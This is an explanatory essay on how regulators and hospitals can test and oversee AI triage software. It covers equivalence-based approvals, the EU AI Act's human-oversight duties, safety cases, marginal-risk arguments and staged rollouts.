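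Medical device regulators mostly do not ask whether a device makes fewer mistakes than a doctor. In the US, makers of moderate-risk devices usually have to show "substantial equivalence" to a product already on the market. European law requires that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, given the current state of the art. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading them. In its trial of 900 patients, the software had to exceed fixed thresholds of 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity, and it reached 87.2 and 90.7. These thresholds involve no comparison with doctors. A hospital can therefore buy an approved triage tool that nobody has tested against nurses.

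The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used for emergency triage, whether or not they outperform people. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule it, and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database, at least two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

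These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for listed uses such as triage to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Triage software could fall into both groups, so a hospital would be wise to plan for the earlier date. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes, so a defence ministry would have to set its own rules.

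A person who can overrule software may never do so. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper on the Act, notes that overseers must also be able to decide when not to use an output. A hospital can check this by planting known errors in simulated cases and counting how many the nurses catch. If they catch almost none, the hospital has met the requirement formally but not in practice.

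### Safety cases and marginal risk

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation, rail and nuclear engineers have long used them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, adapt the method to AI after reviewing 112 studies. Each case has three kinds of element:

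- a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false;
- evidence, such as test results or records from use;
- an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim.

In a safety case for the triage software, the main claim might be that nurses working with it at this hospital will put no more than 11 patients per 1,000 in too low a category. Supporting claims might be that the trial patients resemble the usual ones, that nurses notice when the software is wrong, and that updates do not change the result. The trial could support the first and the planted errors the second. If the hospital has no evidence for the third, the gap is easy to see. A safety case would have listed Boeing's assumption that pilots would react at once to an MCAS failure as a supporting claim, and a reviewer could have asked for the evidence.

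A safety case does not guarantee that anyone has questioned whether the system is safe. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Reviewers of a safety case should therefore include both someone who wants the project to stop and someone who wants it to succeed.

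Arguing from marginal risk means showing that a new system adds no risk beyond what people already accept. Lee and colleagues propose a reusable form of this argument for AI systems that have no agreed right answer to test against. Often the only available comparison is with people or older software that nobody formally certified, so the claim becomes "no worse than baseline". Triage is an example, because experienced nurses can disagree about how urgent a case is. A hospital could have a panel rate decisions by nurses and software without knowing which made each one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning is weaker than a deduction from a known specification.

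A comparative-safety argument has the same structure as aviation's "equivalent level of safety", and its strength depends on its baseline. A system that is no worse than an overworked department at night may still be dangerous. The standard can also weaken over time. If each new version can pass its test while being 10 percent worse than the one before, an error rate of 10 per 1,000 can reach 16 after five replacements. Device approvals based on equivalence to earlier products carry a similar risk. Regulators can prevent this decline by comparing every version with the original baseline, or with a better one as human performance improves.

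Lee and colleagues also point out that many AI products depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. Evidence from an earlier version may then no longer apply. The hospital's contract should require notice of every change and let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

### Does strict testing cost lives?

If the machine really is safer, people come to harm while regulators wait for proof, as RAND's researchers argued about driverless cars. The Department for Transport similarly declines to set a safety standard above that of a careful and competent driver, on the grounds that a stricter one would delay the vehicles and their benefits.

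The hospital can calculate how many extra errors a trial would lead to. If the software works as promised, the 14,700 trial patients sorted by nurses will suffer about 44 more errors than they would have with the software. If the software instead raises errors from 10 to 13 per 1,000, the patients assigned to it will suffer about 44 extra errors, and the hospital will then stop using it. Without a trial, the hospital might use the harmful software for five years on 1,000 patients a week and cause 780 extra errors. Since a trial leads to about 44 extra errors either way, skipping it makes sense only if the hospital is already more than about 94 percent sure that the software is better. Five years is an assumption, but extra errors spread over 260,000 patients are hard to notice without a comparison group.

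Staged deployment further reduces the burden of testing. The hospital can begin by having the software rate every patient without showing anyone the ratings. Because nurses and software rate the same people, this test needs fewer patients, about 6,100 if both misrate the same 5 in every 1,000. It would take about six weeks, and no patient's care would depend on the software. The hospital could then run the randomised trial, and after that let the software sort low-risk patients alone, except for a random tenth whom nurses would continue to sort.

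A staged rollout answers the objection when harm shows up before the next stage begins, someone counts it against a comparison group, and the organisation can go back. Triage can meet all three conditions, because most errors come to light within days. Waymo's expansion on surface streets comes close, since crashes show up at once and the company publishes its mileage. Utah can end its pilot, but the stages were too small to rule out rare serious errors.

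The small early stages of a rollout give little protection against common-mode failure, and they are slow to reveal harms that take years to appear, such as deaths from missed cancers. In these cases a regulator has to limit how many copies run at once or keep a fallback that does not share their software.

The case for adopting AI faster is strongest where people now get no care. A clinic with no triage nurse should compare triage software with an unsorted queue, and a modest trial might be enough to show an improvement. That result would not justify removing nurses from a hospital that has them.
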